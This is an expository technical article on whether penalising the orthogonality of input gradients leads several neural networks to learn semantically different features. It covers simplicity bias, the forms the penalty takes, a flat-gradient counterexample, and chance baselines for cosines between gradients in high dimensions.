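# Whether orthogonal input gradients yield semantically different features

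## Why models are trained to have different input gradients

Gradient orthogonality is a constraint that machine-learning researchers sometimes impose when they train several models on the same data. It penalises a pair of models whose outputs respond to the same small changes in the input. Researchers hope this will make each model rely on a different feature, which is a property of the input that helps to predict the right answer. The models are mostly neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the weights only to minimise the network's errors on labelled examples.

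### Several rules that fit the same data

Suppose that every bird in a set of training photographs appears against a blue sky, and that nothing else does. A network could label all the photographs correctly from the shape of the bird or from the colour of the background. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* to point out that the photographs give no reason to prefer either rule, since the same images and labels could equally belong to a task of recognising skies. The two rules give different labels only on out-of-distribution data, which is distributed differently from the training data, such as photographs of birds in city streets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally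 well on new data from the original source.

Standard training favors some of these rules over others. It usually uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps that each reduce the error a little. Networks trained this way tend to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others, which researchers call simplicity bias.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined the simplest feature by its decision boundary, the line or surface that separates one predicted class from the other. The simplest feature is the one whose boundary needs the fewest straight pieces to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. They then built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph of a vehicle in the other. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so a network could get the label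 from either half. After training four standard image networks, they randomised one half of the test images at a time. Randomising the digits reduced the networks to guessing, while randomising the vehicles made no difference. The vehicles were learnable too, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

The bias can even reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In one of Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets, a simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each of several complex features allowed 100%. The networks still used the simple one and got about 5% of the test cases wrong.

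It is less certain how far simplicity bias extends to everyday photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition for networks with a single hidden layer and show that these networks have the bias. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training also prioritizes a simpler, linear shortcut on a task whose real rule depends on whether two inputs agree.

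Training a network several times with different random seeds changes its starting weights and the order of the examples, but this may not be enough to make it learn different features. Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small images (a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle), each of which predicted the label. They trained 32 networks that differed only in their seeds, and repeated the experiment five times. They then measured how well the networks classified from each image when the other three were random. The best of the 32 scored 99.7% on the digits and between 50.0% and 51.2% on the rest, where guessing scores 50%. The same kind of network scored 68.7% to 89.7% on those other images when each was the only one that predicted the label in training.

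Changing the seed is sometimes more effective. D'Amour and colleagues compared models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, in applications that included medical imaging and language processing. The models did equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on tests designed to probe their behaviour, and some had learned different shortcuts. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that the digit in the collages is so much easier to learn than everything else that every model relies on it, while in other datasets the competing features are closer in difficulty, so chance can affect which ones a model learns. Either way, researchers can't control which features a model learns by changing the seed.

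### Input gradients and the angle between them

To train models to differ, a researcher needs some measure of what each one responds to. The usual choice is the input gradient, which is the vector of partial derivatives of a model's output with respect to its inputs at one data point. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

Take a linear model with two inputs, where $x_1$ measures how blue the background is and $x_2$ how closely the outline matches a bird:

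$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$$

The model predicts "bird" when the output is positive. Its partial derivatives are 3 and 1, so its input gradient is $(3, 1)$ at every point. Raising the blueness by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, while the same increase in the outline score raises it by only 0.1. The gradient is perpendicular to the model's decision boundary, the line $3x_1 + x_2 = 0$.

A neural network's input gradient, unlike a linear model's, changes from point to point. It has one entry for every number in the input, so for Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images, which contain 6,144 numbers each, it has 6,144 entries. Each entry corresponds to a pixel value, and no single one stands for "vehicle", whereas the inputs in the linear example were already features that a person could name.

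Researchers compare two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\nabla f, \nabla g) = \frac{\nabla f \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla f\| \, \|\nabla g\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If a second model is $g(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$, its gradient is $(1, 3)$, the dot product is 6, each vector has length $\sqrt{10}$, and the cosine is $6/10 = 0.6$. A model that uses only the blueness and a model that uses only the outline have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose cosine is 0.

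An orthogonality penalty is a training loss that grows when two models' input gradients align. Some versions use the squared cosine, which is 0.36 for the first of those pairs and 0 for the second. Others use the dot product, which depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions.

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives a small example in which the squared-cosine penalty works as intended. The data has two input features, both positive in one class and both negative in the other, so either feature is enough to tell the classes apart. Networks trained normally tended to learn a diagonal boundary that used both features, whatever their random initialization. The features are equally simple, so simplicity bias gives no reason to drop either. When Ross trained two networks jointly with the penalty, one learned a horizontal boundary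 and the other a vertical one.

The reason is easy to see for linear models. If the data fill both quadrants, a boundary through the origin classifies every point correctly only when neither weight is negative. Two such models with gradients $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ have the dot product $ac + bd$. Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both terms are zero, which means one model uses only $x_1$ and the other uses only $x_2$. This argument requires both models to be accurate. Without that requirement, the models $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ would satisfy the penalty equally well, even though each uses both inputs.

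### The argument for orthogonality

To get from this two-input case to photographs of birds, one has to accept three premises:

1. A model's input gradient shows which feature the model uses.
2. Two models with orthogonal input gradients therefore use different features.
3. Different features in the training data are ones that a person would recognise as different.

If all of this holds, a researcher can train two models with the penalty and expect one to respond to birds and the other to sky, without specifying either feature in advance. Teney and colleagues rely on the opening premise when they describe input gradients as "indicative of the features used by the model". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also presents orthogonal input gradients as a way to enforce "independence" between models and so obtain a diverse set.

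Each premise can fail. An input gradient describes only how the output responds to tiny changes around one input, and Ross warns that it can be very small far from the decision boundary. A feature may therefore determine a prediction but barely show up in the gradient.

Models can also have orthogonal gradients when they use different pixels of the same object. Teney and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they trained their models one after another. On the collages, each new model would use another pixel of the same digit and never move to a different part of the image. Training all the models in parallel worked better, so they adopted that approach.

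Teney and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee that a person would recognise the features as different, and they accept that a model may end up with a mixture of robust and spurious features. Features are semantically different, roughly, if they depend on different things in the scene that a person could name and vary separately, but the formula for the cosine has no terms for things in a scene.

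### Ensembles, collections and the origins of the method

How much these failures matter depends on what the models are used for. An ensemble combines its models' predictions, for instance by averaging them, and tends to be more accurate than its individual members when they make different mistakes. Two models that rely on different pixels of the same digit may well make different mistakes, in which case combining them improves accuracy even though both use the digit.

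A user who chooses one model from a collection needs at least one that relies on the right feature. If a hundred bird classifiers all detect sky, each from a different patch of pixels, none is useful for photos taken on a city street. Choosing the right model also requires information that the training data lack, such as a few labelled examples from the new setting or an expert's judgement of what each model responds to.

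Ordinary ensembles do not pick up the complex features that a collection of models is meant to capture. Shah and colleagues combined networks trained independently on their synthetic data, and the combined predictions still ignored every complex feature.

The method began with attempts to control how models reach their predictions. In 2017 Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez trained a model, marked the inputs where its gradient was largest, and penalised the next model for having large gradients in the same places. This procedure fails on Ross's two-input example. The first model's diagonal boundary gives both inputs large gradients, so the next model is penalised for using either. Ross's thesis therefore proposed training the models together, with a squared-cosine penalty. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018), Ross, Weiwei Pan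 and Doshi-Velez looked for several accurate rules. They expected standard techniques to return one complex model that combined the rules, and wanted the rules separate so that people could understand them.

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) then used the squared-cosine penalty to build ensembles in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*. They wanted the models to have local independence, meaning that infinitesimal random changes to an input should change two models' outputs independently. In one set of tests, they trained on the half of the data nearest the centre and tested on the outer half. On the ionosphere dataset, their ensemble scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while an ensemble of networks with different random starts scored 0.87. On the sonar dataset, both scored 0.81. The gain on ionosphere is good evidence that the penalty can make an ensemble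 more robust, but weak evidence about features, because an ensemble can improve without any of its members using a feature that a person would recognise.

Teney and colleagues developed a very similar penalty and learned of Ross's only after writing their paper. They wanted to overcome simplicity bias, and started from methods that train one model to differ from a deliberately biased one. Their penalty used the dot product of the input gradients, and they trained collections of up to 96 networks from which a user would select one. With this new purpose, the method relied far more on the claim that models with orthogonal input gradients use different features.

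In a follow-up, *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) adopted the squared cosine and built on Ross's idea of independence. They also added a second loss, which keeps each model's gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary. They observed that without such a restriction, two models could have orthogonal gradients and still make identical predictions on every natural image.

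## What the penalty guarantees near a data point

The squared-cosine penalty approximates a condition that Ross and colleagues define without gradients. They call two models $f$ and $g$ locally independent at an input $x$ if the small change to $x$ that increases $g$ the most leaves $f$ unchanged. Two approximations turn this condition into a formula that can be computed quickly enough to use in training, and both are accurate only when the change to $x$ is very small.

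### From a small step to a dot product

To apply the condition directly, one would search all the inputs within some distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ for the one where $g$ is largest, written $x_{g\max}$, and see how far $f$ moves on the way there. The independence error of the two models is the average of the squared change over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x_{g\max}) - f(x)\right)^2\right]$$

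The search is slow, because training would have to repeat it at every data point each time the weights change. The first approximation avoids it. Over a very short distance $g$ rises fastest along its own gradient, so the search would end near

$$x_{g\max} \approx x + \epsilon \nabla g(x)$$

The second approximation treats $f$ as a straight-line function near $x$ (a first-order Taylor expansion). Its change is then the dot product of its gradient with the step:

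$$f(x + \epsilon \nabla g(x)) - f(x) \approx \epsilon \, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla g(x)$$

For the linear models $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $g = x_1 + 3x_2$, the dot product of the gradients is 6. A step of 0.01 times $g$'s gradient adds 0.01 to $x_1$ and 0.03 to $x_2$, which raises $f$ by exactly 0.06, the step size times the dot product. For a neural network, this formula leaves out an error that grows with the square of the step, and when the gradients are orthogonal, that error is the entire change in $f$.

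Doubling a model's output doubles the dot product of its input gradient with another model's, but doesn't change its predictions. Ross and colleagues found it helpful to divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine.

### Independent responses to noise

The cosine of the angle between the gradients is also, to first order, the correlation between the changes in the two models' outputs when small random noise is added to the inputs. If the noise added to each input is drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the output changes have covariance $\sigma^2 \, \nabla f \cdot \nabla g$ and standard deviations $\sigma\|\nabla f\|$ and $\sigma\|\nabla g\|$, to first order. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations cancels $\sigma$ and gives the cosine.

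Both changes are weighted sums of the same Gaussian numbers, so their correlation determines everything about how they depend on each other. Their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one change reduces the uncertainty about the other, is

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 - \cos^2(\nabla f, \nabla g)\right)$$

The unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

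| Cosine | Squared cosine | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.830 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Orthogonal, nonzero gradients therefore make the two responses independent as the noise approaches zero. When the gradients are nearly orthogonal, the mutual information between the responses is about half the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, so penalizing the squared cosine is nearly equivalent to penalizing the mutual information.

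The guarantee covers how the two models' outputs change around one point. It cannot make the predictions themselves independent, because two accurate models agree on nearly every training label. In their follow-up paper, Teney and colleagues call a set of models "globally independent" when every pair is locally independent at every point in a dataset. This definition covers more points, but the noise around each one is still infinitesimal.

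The guarantee also depends on the units of the inputs, because the noise has the same size in every input. The models $3x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - 3x_2$ have orthogonal gradients. Recording $x_1$ in units ten times as large makes its values ten times smaller, so both models need ten times the weight on it to make the same predictions. Their gradients become $(30, 1)$ and $(10, -3)$, with a cosine of 0.95, even though neither model has changed what it relies on. Ross and colleagues recommend standardising the inputs first, which fixes a scale but doesn't show that it is the right one. Their original definition also allowed only steps to inputs that could occur in real data, a restriction that the gradient formula drops.

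### The training loss

For a set of models $f_1, \dots, f_M$, Ross and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid f_m(x))\right] + \lambda \sum_{\ell \neq m} \mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2(\nabla f_m(x), \nabla f_\ell(x))\right]$$

The first sum is the ordinary prediction error, which is high when a model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The second is the average squared cosine over all pairs of models, and it needs no labels. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and how close the gradients are to orthogonal.

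The penalty usually makes the models' input gradients nearly orthogonal at the data points. On the ionosphere dataset, with ordinary random test data, networks that differed only in their random starts had an average squared cosine between gradients that rounds to 1. With the penalty it rounded to 0, and the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.9 to 0.3. On the mushroom dataset the squared cosine also rounded to 0, but the errors still had a correlation of 0.9. The mushroom models made very few errors, so that correlation may not mean much, but it does show that models with orthogonal gradients at the data points can still make similar mistakes.

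### Squared cosine, dot product and other forms

The squared cosine is lowest when the gradients are orthogonal and equally high whether they point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Ross chose it for this reason and because it penalizes nearly orthogonal gradients only slightly.

Teney and colleagues instead add up the plain dot products over all pairs of models and all training points:

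$$\lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{k} \nabla f_i(x_k) \cdot \nabla f_j(x_k)$$

This sum keeps falling past orthogonality as the gradients turn to oppose each other. Accurate models can have opposed gradients even if they use the same input. Suppose that $x_1$ is 1 at every training point of one class and −1 at every training point of the other. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = 2x_1 - x_1^3$ give identical outputs at these points, but their slopes there are 1 and −1. The dot product of their gradients is therefore −1, lower than the 0 that two models would get for using different inputs.

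In a larger collection, the sum can be low even when many gradients are identical. The dot products of 32 mutually orthogonal gradients of length 1 add up to 0. If 16 of the gradients are instead identical and the other 16 point the opposite way, the total is −32, the lowest possible for 32 gradients of that length.

Shortening the gradients also lowers their dot product whenever it is positive. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can shorten gradients as a side effect. In their image tests, penalties that only shorten the gradients did almost as well on one benchmark and clearly worse on another, so shortening explains at most part of the benefit.

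Gradients can also become shorter even when no penalty is applied. In *Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023) compare the gradients of the log-probability that each model gives to the correct label. As training converges, this probability approaches 1, the log-probability levels off, and the gradient's length approaches 0. They therefore rescale every gradient to length 1 and penalise each pair using a kernel, a function that decreases with the distance between them. This penalty is also lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions.

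*TRS* (2021), a paper on protecting ensembles against inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors, uses the absolute value of the cosine. It argues that the minimum of the plain cosine makes two models behave in contradictory rather than diverse ways. The table compares the five forms for two gradients of length 1, using the simplest version of the kernel.

| Penalty | Same direction | Orthogonal | Opposed | Effect of halving both lengths |
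|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared cosine | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Absolute cosine | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Plain cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | None |
| Dot product | 1 | 0 | −1 | A quarter of the value |
| Kernel on rescaled gradients | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | None |

In practice, short gradients can lower even the squared cosine penalty, because Ross adds 0.000001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Two identical gradients of length 0.01 then get a penalty of about 0.01 instead of 1.

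In theory, the squared cosine clearly fits the goal better, but the experiments do not favour it. In their supplement, Teney and colleagues report that cosine distances worked no better than summed dot products, and that rescaling the gradients did not work. They also list a "square" that "did not work at all", but that test squared each entry of a gradient before the comparison, so it is not evidence against squaring the cosine.

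Replacing each gradient entry with its absolute value worked about as well as using the gradients unchanged, although it sets a stricter condition. The gradients of $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are orthogonal, but their dot product is 2 when absolute values are used. With absolute values, the dot product is zero only if no input has a nonzero gradient in both models.

The follow-up paper compared the two main forms of the penalty on the collages of four small images. It trained 128 models with the dot product and 1,024 with the squared cosine, then averaged the accuracy of the best model for each of the four images. The average was 79.2% for the dot product and 71.9% for the squared cosine. Because the dot product penalty does not enforce orthogonality, its success is weak support for the claim that orthogonal gradients are what separates features.

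### Flat gradients at the training points

A model can also make its gradient orthogonal to another's by flattening its response to a feature at the training points while still using the feature everywhere else. Take the same training data, where $x_1$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and add a second input $x_2$ that varies freely. Let

$$f = x_1, \qquad g = \tfrac{1}{2}(3x_1 - x_1^3) + e\,x_2$$

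where $e$ is a small number such as 0.01. The gradient of $g$ is $\left(\tfrac{3}{2}(1 - x_1^2),\, e\right)$. Its first entry is zero wherever $x_1$ is 1 or −1, so at every training point the two gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, e)$. They are exactly orthogonal. The squared cosine, the dot product and the mutual information are all zero.

Even so, $x_1$ decides almost all of $g$'s predictions. At the training points $g$ equals $1 + 0.01x_2$ or $-1 + 0.01x_2$, so $x_2$ could change the predicted class only if $|x_2|$ were greater than 100. The decision boundaries of the two models almost coincide. They cross at the origin, where $g$'s gradient is $(1.5, 0.01)$ and its cosine similarity with $f$'s gradient is above 0.9999. The penalty misses this alignment because there are no training points there.

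Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 changes $f$ by 0.1 and $g$ by only about −0.016. The change in $g$ is a second-order effect, so it grows with the square of the step, and the Taylor expansion leaves it out. Lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0 reduces both outputs by exactly 1.

The two models do make different predictions on some new data. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, $f$ is 2 and $g$ is −1, so they predict opposite classes, both because of $x_1$. Trinh and colleagues argue that diverse input gradients guarantee different functions. That is true of $f$ and $g$, but two different functions can use the same feature.

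I chose these formulas by hand, and a trained network might never arrive at them.

Ordinary networks can build something similar from tanh units, a common component that flattens out for large inputs. For example, $\tanh(5x_1) + 0.01x_2$ has a cosine of only 0.09 with $f$ at the training points. Ross and colleagues found that their penalty behaved inconsistently in networks with such units but worked well with rectifiers, and they suggest the reason may be that rectifiers keep rising in a straight line instead of flattening. Ross also saw networks flatten their outputs near the edges of the training data under a strong penalty on gradient length. Neither observation measures how often a network satisfies an orthogonality penalty by flattening.

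*TRS* proves a bound on the chance that an altered input which fools one model also fools another. The bound depends on the angle between the models' gradients and on how fast each gradient can change as the input changes. If a gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a first-order prediction over a step of length $s$ can be wrong by up to $\beta s^2/2$. Near $x_1 = 1$ the gradient of $g$ changes at a rate of about 3, which allows an error of about 0.015 for a step of 0.1, close to the actual change. Orthogonality therefore limits what happens away from a data point only if the models are also smooth.

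The paper's experiments on small colour photographs fit this account. An ensemble trained with only the cosine penalty kept 56.1% accuracy against an attack that takes one step along the gradient, compared with 28.2% for a standard ensemble. Against an attack half the size that recalculates the gradient at each of 50 small steps, its accuracy was 0%, below the standard ensemble's 4.2%. Adding a smoothness term raised its accuracy against this second attack to 50.6%.

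### Longer steps and their cost

A penalty that used steps of a fixed length could detect some of what the gradients miss. Suppose we run Ross and colleagues' original search with $\epsilon = 0.1$. At $x_1 = -1$, $g$ is at the bottom of a dip, and moving $x_1$ to about −1.1 raises it most. This changes $f$ by about 0.1, so the independence error is no longer zero. At $x_1 = 1$, $g$ is at the top of a hump, so the search changes only $x_2$ and $f$ stays the same. Swapping the models' roles helps only a little at this distance, since raising $f$ by 0.1 changes $g$ by about 0.015.

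Longer steps reveal more, and raising $x_1$ by 0.5 from −1 changes $g$ by 0.31. But a step of 2 would turn a training point of one class into a training point of the other, so two accurate models would both have to change their output. The useful length is somewhere in between, and in real data nobody knows in advance how far apart a feature's values are.

Even the gradient version takes more computation than standard training. Training uses backpropagation to find how the loss depends on each weight. The penalty contains derivatives with respect to the inputs, so finding how it depends on the weights takes second derivatives. For Ross and colleagues, training with the penalty took about 1.5 times as long as training the same networks from random starts. For Trinh and colleagues, one pass through the data with ten networks took about 101 seconds instead of 31. Teney and colleagues reduced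 the computation by training small classifiers on top of one shared network, and ran all their experiments on a laptop. A linear classifier needs no second derivatives, because its input gradient is its list of weights.

These are mixed derivatives, taken once with respect to the inputs and once with respect to the weights, and one extra backward pass computes them. Ross notes that penalising a model's curvature exactly would multiply the computation by the number of inputs, which is over 150,000 for each photograph in ImageNet, a standard image collection.

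A single step of fixed length takes little computation by comparison. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, used one to approximate a penalty on gradient length. It needed two ordinary backward passes and no second derivatives, and was roughly 50% faster on networks for small colour photographs. The slow part of Ross and colleagues' original definition is the search for the point where $g$ is largest, since every step of the search needs another pass through the network. Taking one step along $g$'s gradient instead would be faster, but in the flat-gradient example this gradient points along $x_2$, so a step of any length would leave $f$ unchanged.

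## How close to orthogonal random directions already are

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. An image network's input gradient has thousands of entries, so two networks may have nearly orthogonal gradients even if they use the same features and were trained without an orthogonality penalty.

### The cosine of two random directions

Take two directions in $D$ dimensions, each equally likely to point anywhere, and choose the axes so that one of them lies along the first axis. The other is a vector $u$ of length 1, and the cosine between the two is its first entry, $u_1$. The squares of its $D$ entries add up to 1. No axis is special, so every squared entry has the same expected value, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains:

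$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{D}$$

The cosine averages zero, because $u$ is equally likely to point either way along the axis. Its typical size (the root mean square) is $1/\sqrt{D}$.

| Inputs ($D$) | Example | Expected squared cosine | Typical cosine | Matching angle | Chance of a cosine beyond ±0.1 is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ross's two-feature data | 0.5 | 0.71 | 45° | (no useful bound) |
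| 24 | A table with 24 columns | 0.042 | 0.20 | 78° | (no useful bound) |
| 784 | A handwritten digit, 28 × 28 grey pixels | 0.0013 | 0.036 | 88.0° | 4% |
| 3,072 | A colour photograph, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.00033 | 0.018 | 89.0° | 4 in 10 million |
| 150,528 | A colour photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 0.0000066 | 0.0026 | 89.9° | 1 in $10^{326}$ |

The last column comes from a bound that *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) proves for random vectors whose entries are all $1/\sqrt{D}$ or $-1/\sqrt{D}$. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of $D$ terms, each equally likely to be $1/D$ or $-1/D$. The cosine is therefore like the result of $D$ coin tosses, with the number of tails subtracted from the number of heads and the difference divided by $D$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such sums stray from their average, gives

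$$P(|\cos| > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-D\epsilon^2/2}$$

In 3,072 dimensions, a cosine above 0.1 requires at least 1,690 heads in 3,072 coin flips, where 1,536 are expected. The same bound holds for directions that can point anywhere, but it overstates the chance. *Great Minds Think Alike* (Wang, Siskind and Wang, 2024) derives the exact distribution of the cosine, which puts the chance at about 3 in 100 million. In three dimensions, every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so everyday experience of angles is a poor guide to the angles between gradients of image networks.

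### How many orthogonal directions there are

At most $D$ nonzero vectors can be exactly orthogonal to each other in $D$ dimensions. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives a short proof. If a weighted sum of such vectors is zero, taking its dot product with any one of them leaves only that vector's term, so that vector's weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a $D$-dimensional space can contain at most $D$ linearly independent vectors.

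The limit no longer applies if the vectors only have to be nearly orthogonal. Allowing cosines between −0.1 and 0.1, for example, allows angles between 84 and 96 degrees (Luisto, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, 2025). Paul Kainen and Věra Kůrková discovered in 1993 that the number of vectors that fit within such a tolerance grows exponentially with the dimension, according to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018). *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) showed that drawing vectors at random produces such a set with high probability.

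The tail bound gives a rough count. Among $M$ random directions there are about $M^2/2$ pairs, and each pair has a chance of at most $2e^{-D\epsilon^2/2}$ of exceeding the tolerance $\epsilon$. A set of $M$ directions with no such pair must therefore exist whenever

$$M < e^{D\epsilon^2/4}$$

For 150,528 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives about $10^{163}$ directions. For 3,072 inputs it gives only about 2,200, fewer than the 3,072 directions that can be exactly orthogonal. Increasing the tolerance to 0.2 raises that to 22 trillion. The growth is exponential, but it matters only when $D$ is large compared with $1/\epsilon^2$.

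The two counts explain an apparent disagreement between the main papers on the method. Ross and colleagues state that a dataset with $D$ inputs can support at most $D$ locally independent models, which is correct for exact orthogonality with nonzero gradients. Teney and colleagues write in their follow-up that the number of models satisfying the same constraint grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is correct only for near orthogonality. Training with a penalty reaches near orthogonality at best, so on photographs the number of available directions barely limits how many models a collection can contain.

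### Comparing a cosine with chance

If two models have 24 inputs, a cosine of 0.05 between their gradients is a quarter of the typical value for random directions, so the gradients are less alike than random directions usually are. With 150,528 inputs, the same cosine is 19 times the typical value, so the gradients are far more alike than random directions usually are.

The right baseline also depends on how researchers summarise the cosines. For random directions, squared cosines average $1/D$ and signed cosines average zero. The signed average gets closer to zero as more images are included, so even a small positive average over many images can be strong evidence of alignment. The largest cosine in a collection grows with the number of pairs. For example, 32 random directions in 3,072 dimensions form 496 pairs, and the largest absolute cosine among them is usually about 0.06. *Distributions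 of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) works out how such extremes behave.

Counting every input as a separate dimension can make the baseline too low. If a network's gradient were constant within each 4 × 4 block of pixels, a gradient with 3,072 entries would have only 192 free values, and the typical cosine would rise from 0.018 to 0.07. Untrained networks with the same design give a better baseline because their gradients have whatever smoothness the design imposes. Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of untrained image network and found that their cosines clustered tightly around zero.

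### A penalty with little left to reduce

The squared cosine only weakly penalises gradients that are already close to orthogonal, because its slope is twice the cosine. The slope is 1.8 at a cosine of 0.9, but only 0.036, one fiftieth as much, at 0.018, the typical chance value for a small colour photograph. At 0.018, the penalty itself is about 0.0003. Ross and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$, the penalty's weight in the training loss, between 0.0001 and 10, and even the largest would raise this to only 0.003. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on image networks that start with random weights until training begins to align their gradients.

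Penalties that use the signed cosine do not fade in this way, because the plain cosine has a slope of 1 with respect to itself everywhere. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, combine the signed cosines of all pairs in a formula that gives the most closely aligned pair the most weight. They had a different problem with rectifiers, which output zero for every negative input. The rectifiers left many zeros in the gradients, and the products of those zeros gave no training signal, so they switched to a variant that keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

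### Gradients of trained networks

Training on the same data, however, can push networks' gradients together, as it did in Ross and colleagues' tests on tables of data. For networks that differed only in their random starts, the average squared cosine between gradients was between 0.8 and 1 on all five benchmark datasets. On hospital records used to predict which patients would die, it was 0.9 with the full dataset and 0.8 with 1,000 patients. Random directions would give about 0.04 for a table with 24 columns, so the penalty had a lot of similarity to reduce in these models.

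Tabular data does not always produce such agreement. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used input gradients to select the most important measurements of proteins and gene activity in coral. When only the random seed changed, the selections overlapped no more than random ones would, while a standard statistical test selected the same measurements every time. The study compared lists of top-ranked inputs and gives no cosines. It still shows that the starting weights can largely determine a gradient when there are very few samples.

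This is probably because gradient descent changes the first layer of an ordinary network only by adding multiples of the training inputs to its weights. With 13 samples, those weights can change in at most 13 directions. They keep their random starting values in all other directions, unless the training loss includes a term that shrinks them. Training on many photographs similarly leaves the weights little changed in most directions, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together and the images vary little in most other directions.

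Measurements on image networks fit this explanation. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet, three of which were ResNets with different numbers of layers. The average cosine between two networks' gradients ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, and they described the gradients as almost orthogonal. At the usual input size of 150,528 values, however, these averages are about 4 to 16 times the typical cosine of two random directions, so the gradients were more alike than chance would make them.

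Wang and colleagues trained 100 networks of the same design from each of two sets of starting weights. Networks that differed in both starting weights and the order of examples had an average cosine of 0.075. Sharing the starting weights raised it to between 0.086 and 0.088, while sharing only the order made no difference. Most of their experiments used images with 3,072 inputs, for which a typical chance value is 0.018. The cosine also rose with network width, and a narrow network was more similar to a wide one than to another narrow one. A penalty may therefore have more to reduce in larger networks, although the wider networks in these experiments were still small by current standards.

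Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles of five networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with and without a penalty for aligned input gradients. They compared the largest cosine between any two networks' gradients in each ensemble. The values were higher without the penalty, so the penalty did separate gradients that ordinary training had partly aligned.

Depth is another reason for low cosines. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that in an untrained plain rectifier network, the correlation between the network's gradients at different inputs halves with each added layer, so ten layers reduce it about a thousandfold. In a deep network the gradient comes to resemble white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. Training may change this, but if a network's own gradients at two slightly different images are only weakly related, a low cosine with another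 network's gradient is poor evidence that the two networks use different features.

### Nearly orthogonal networks that respond alike

Liu and colleagues also moved a photograph of an anemone fish along the gradient of one of their five networks, VGG-16, and along a random direction orthogonal to it, and mapped where each network stopped labeling the photograph correctly. These boundaries lined up well across the networks. Along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets gave "orange" as their first wrong label, even though their gradients had an average cosine of only 0.02 with VGG-16's. That is still about eight times the typical value for a random direction, so a long enough step along one network's gradient can noticeably affect another network. This helps explain why images altered to fool one network often fool others.

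Gradients with an average cosine of 0.075 can also have a component in common across all the networks. Suppose that each gradient, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.27 along one shared direction and that the rest is unrelated to the other networks. Any two gradients then have a cosine of about $0.27^2$, or 0.075. Averaging the gradients of 100 networks keeps the shared part and cancels most of the rest, so the averages of two separate groups of 100 would have a cosine of about 0.89. Wang and colleagues did find that the average gradients of large groups had cosines close to 1, even when the groups differed in width or depth. Networks whose gradients were closer to the average direction also had lower test error, which suggests that the shared part matters for their predictions.

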